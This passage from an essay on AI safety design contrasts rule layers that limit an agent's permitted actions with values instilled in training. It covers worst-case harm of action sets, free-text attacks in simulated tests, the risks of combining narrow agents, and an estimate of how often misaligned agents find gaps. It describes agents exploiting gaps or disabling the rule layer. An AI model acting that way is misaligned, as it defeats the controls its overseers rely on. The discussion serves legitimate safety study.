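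Now suppose the shop adds a thirteenth command that lets the agent write messages in its own words. The agent becomes much more useful because it can answer questions that no standard reply covers, but it could also ask customers for their card numbers or talk them out of valid claims. In tests of LEANGUARD on simulated workplaces, the attacks that still succeeded did their harm through free-text replies. Although the agent still has only thirteen commands, the shop can no longer calculate the worst result.

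Even a perfect sandbox around the general agent's code would not contain it, because the agent would still be free to say anything to anyone. Its owner could restrict whom it talks to and what it says, and each restriction would help, but enough of them would turn it into something like the refund agent.

### The price of generality

This trade-off has a simple mathematical form. Let A be a permitted set and A′ a larger one that contains it. Let V be the best result that a perfectly motivated and skilled agent could achieve with a given set, and let H_max again be the worst harm that the set allows. Then

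V(A) ≤ V(A′) and H_max(A) ≤ H_max(A′).

Adding actions can never reduce what the best agent could achieve or what the worst could destroy, but it can increase one much more than the other. Letting the refund agent look up delivery records makes it much more useful and adds almost no danger, while letting it send refunds to any bank account adds a lot of danger for little benefit. Much of the skill in designing a rule layer is finding actions that add much more usefulness than danger.

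Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this is enough. He welcomes verified software but says it would be uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. The reader who asked about psychology also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if AI did only tasks that people can verify. Nobody has a good estimate. Ammann's partial answer is that developers can reuse a world model and a specification with each new AI model, which spreads the work of building them across many models.

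A company could also replace one general agent with many narrow ones. This keeps each list of commands short, but the company has to check the agents together. For example, an agent that can order exchanges and another that can update customers' addresses may each be safe alone, but together they can send a new laptop to a stranger. With fifty agents, such combinations may be as hard to check as a general agent's actions.

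### What trained values still have to do

The rule layer doesn't rank the actions it permits. AlphaGo needs only skill to choose among legal moves, because the rules of Go also define winning. The refund agent needs something closer to fairness, because it has to judge whether a blurry photo shows a broken cup and pay a valid claim even when refusing would be just as easy.

A general agent would have to supply far more. When it gives medical or financial advice, its honesty and its concern for the person it is advising have to come from its training. It also has to notice harms that no rule mentions, follow a rule's purpose when the wording leaves a gap, and refrain from disabling the rule layer even if it finds a way to.

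Designers can move some of these judgements into the rule layer. Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for grading specifications includes some that use neural networks to recognise human concepts, and others written in ordinary language that an AI system interprets. Such specifications can cover much more than hand-written code. But whether one blocks a cruel message depends on what the network has learned about cruelty, so the designers have to trust the values and judgement of a second trained system.

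Good values also make the gaps in a rule layer less dangerous, because an agent with harmful aims would search for them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given an agent harmful aims, and that such an agent would find a serious gap half the time. The chance of both would be one in 200. If the agent were no more likely to find a gap than one behaving normally, which might stumble on one 1% of the time, the chance would be one in 10,000.
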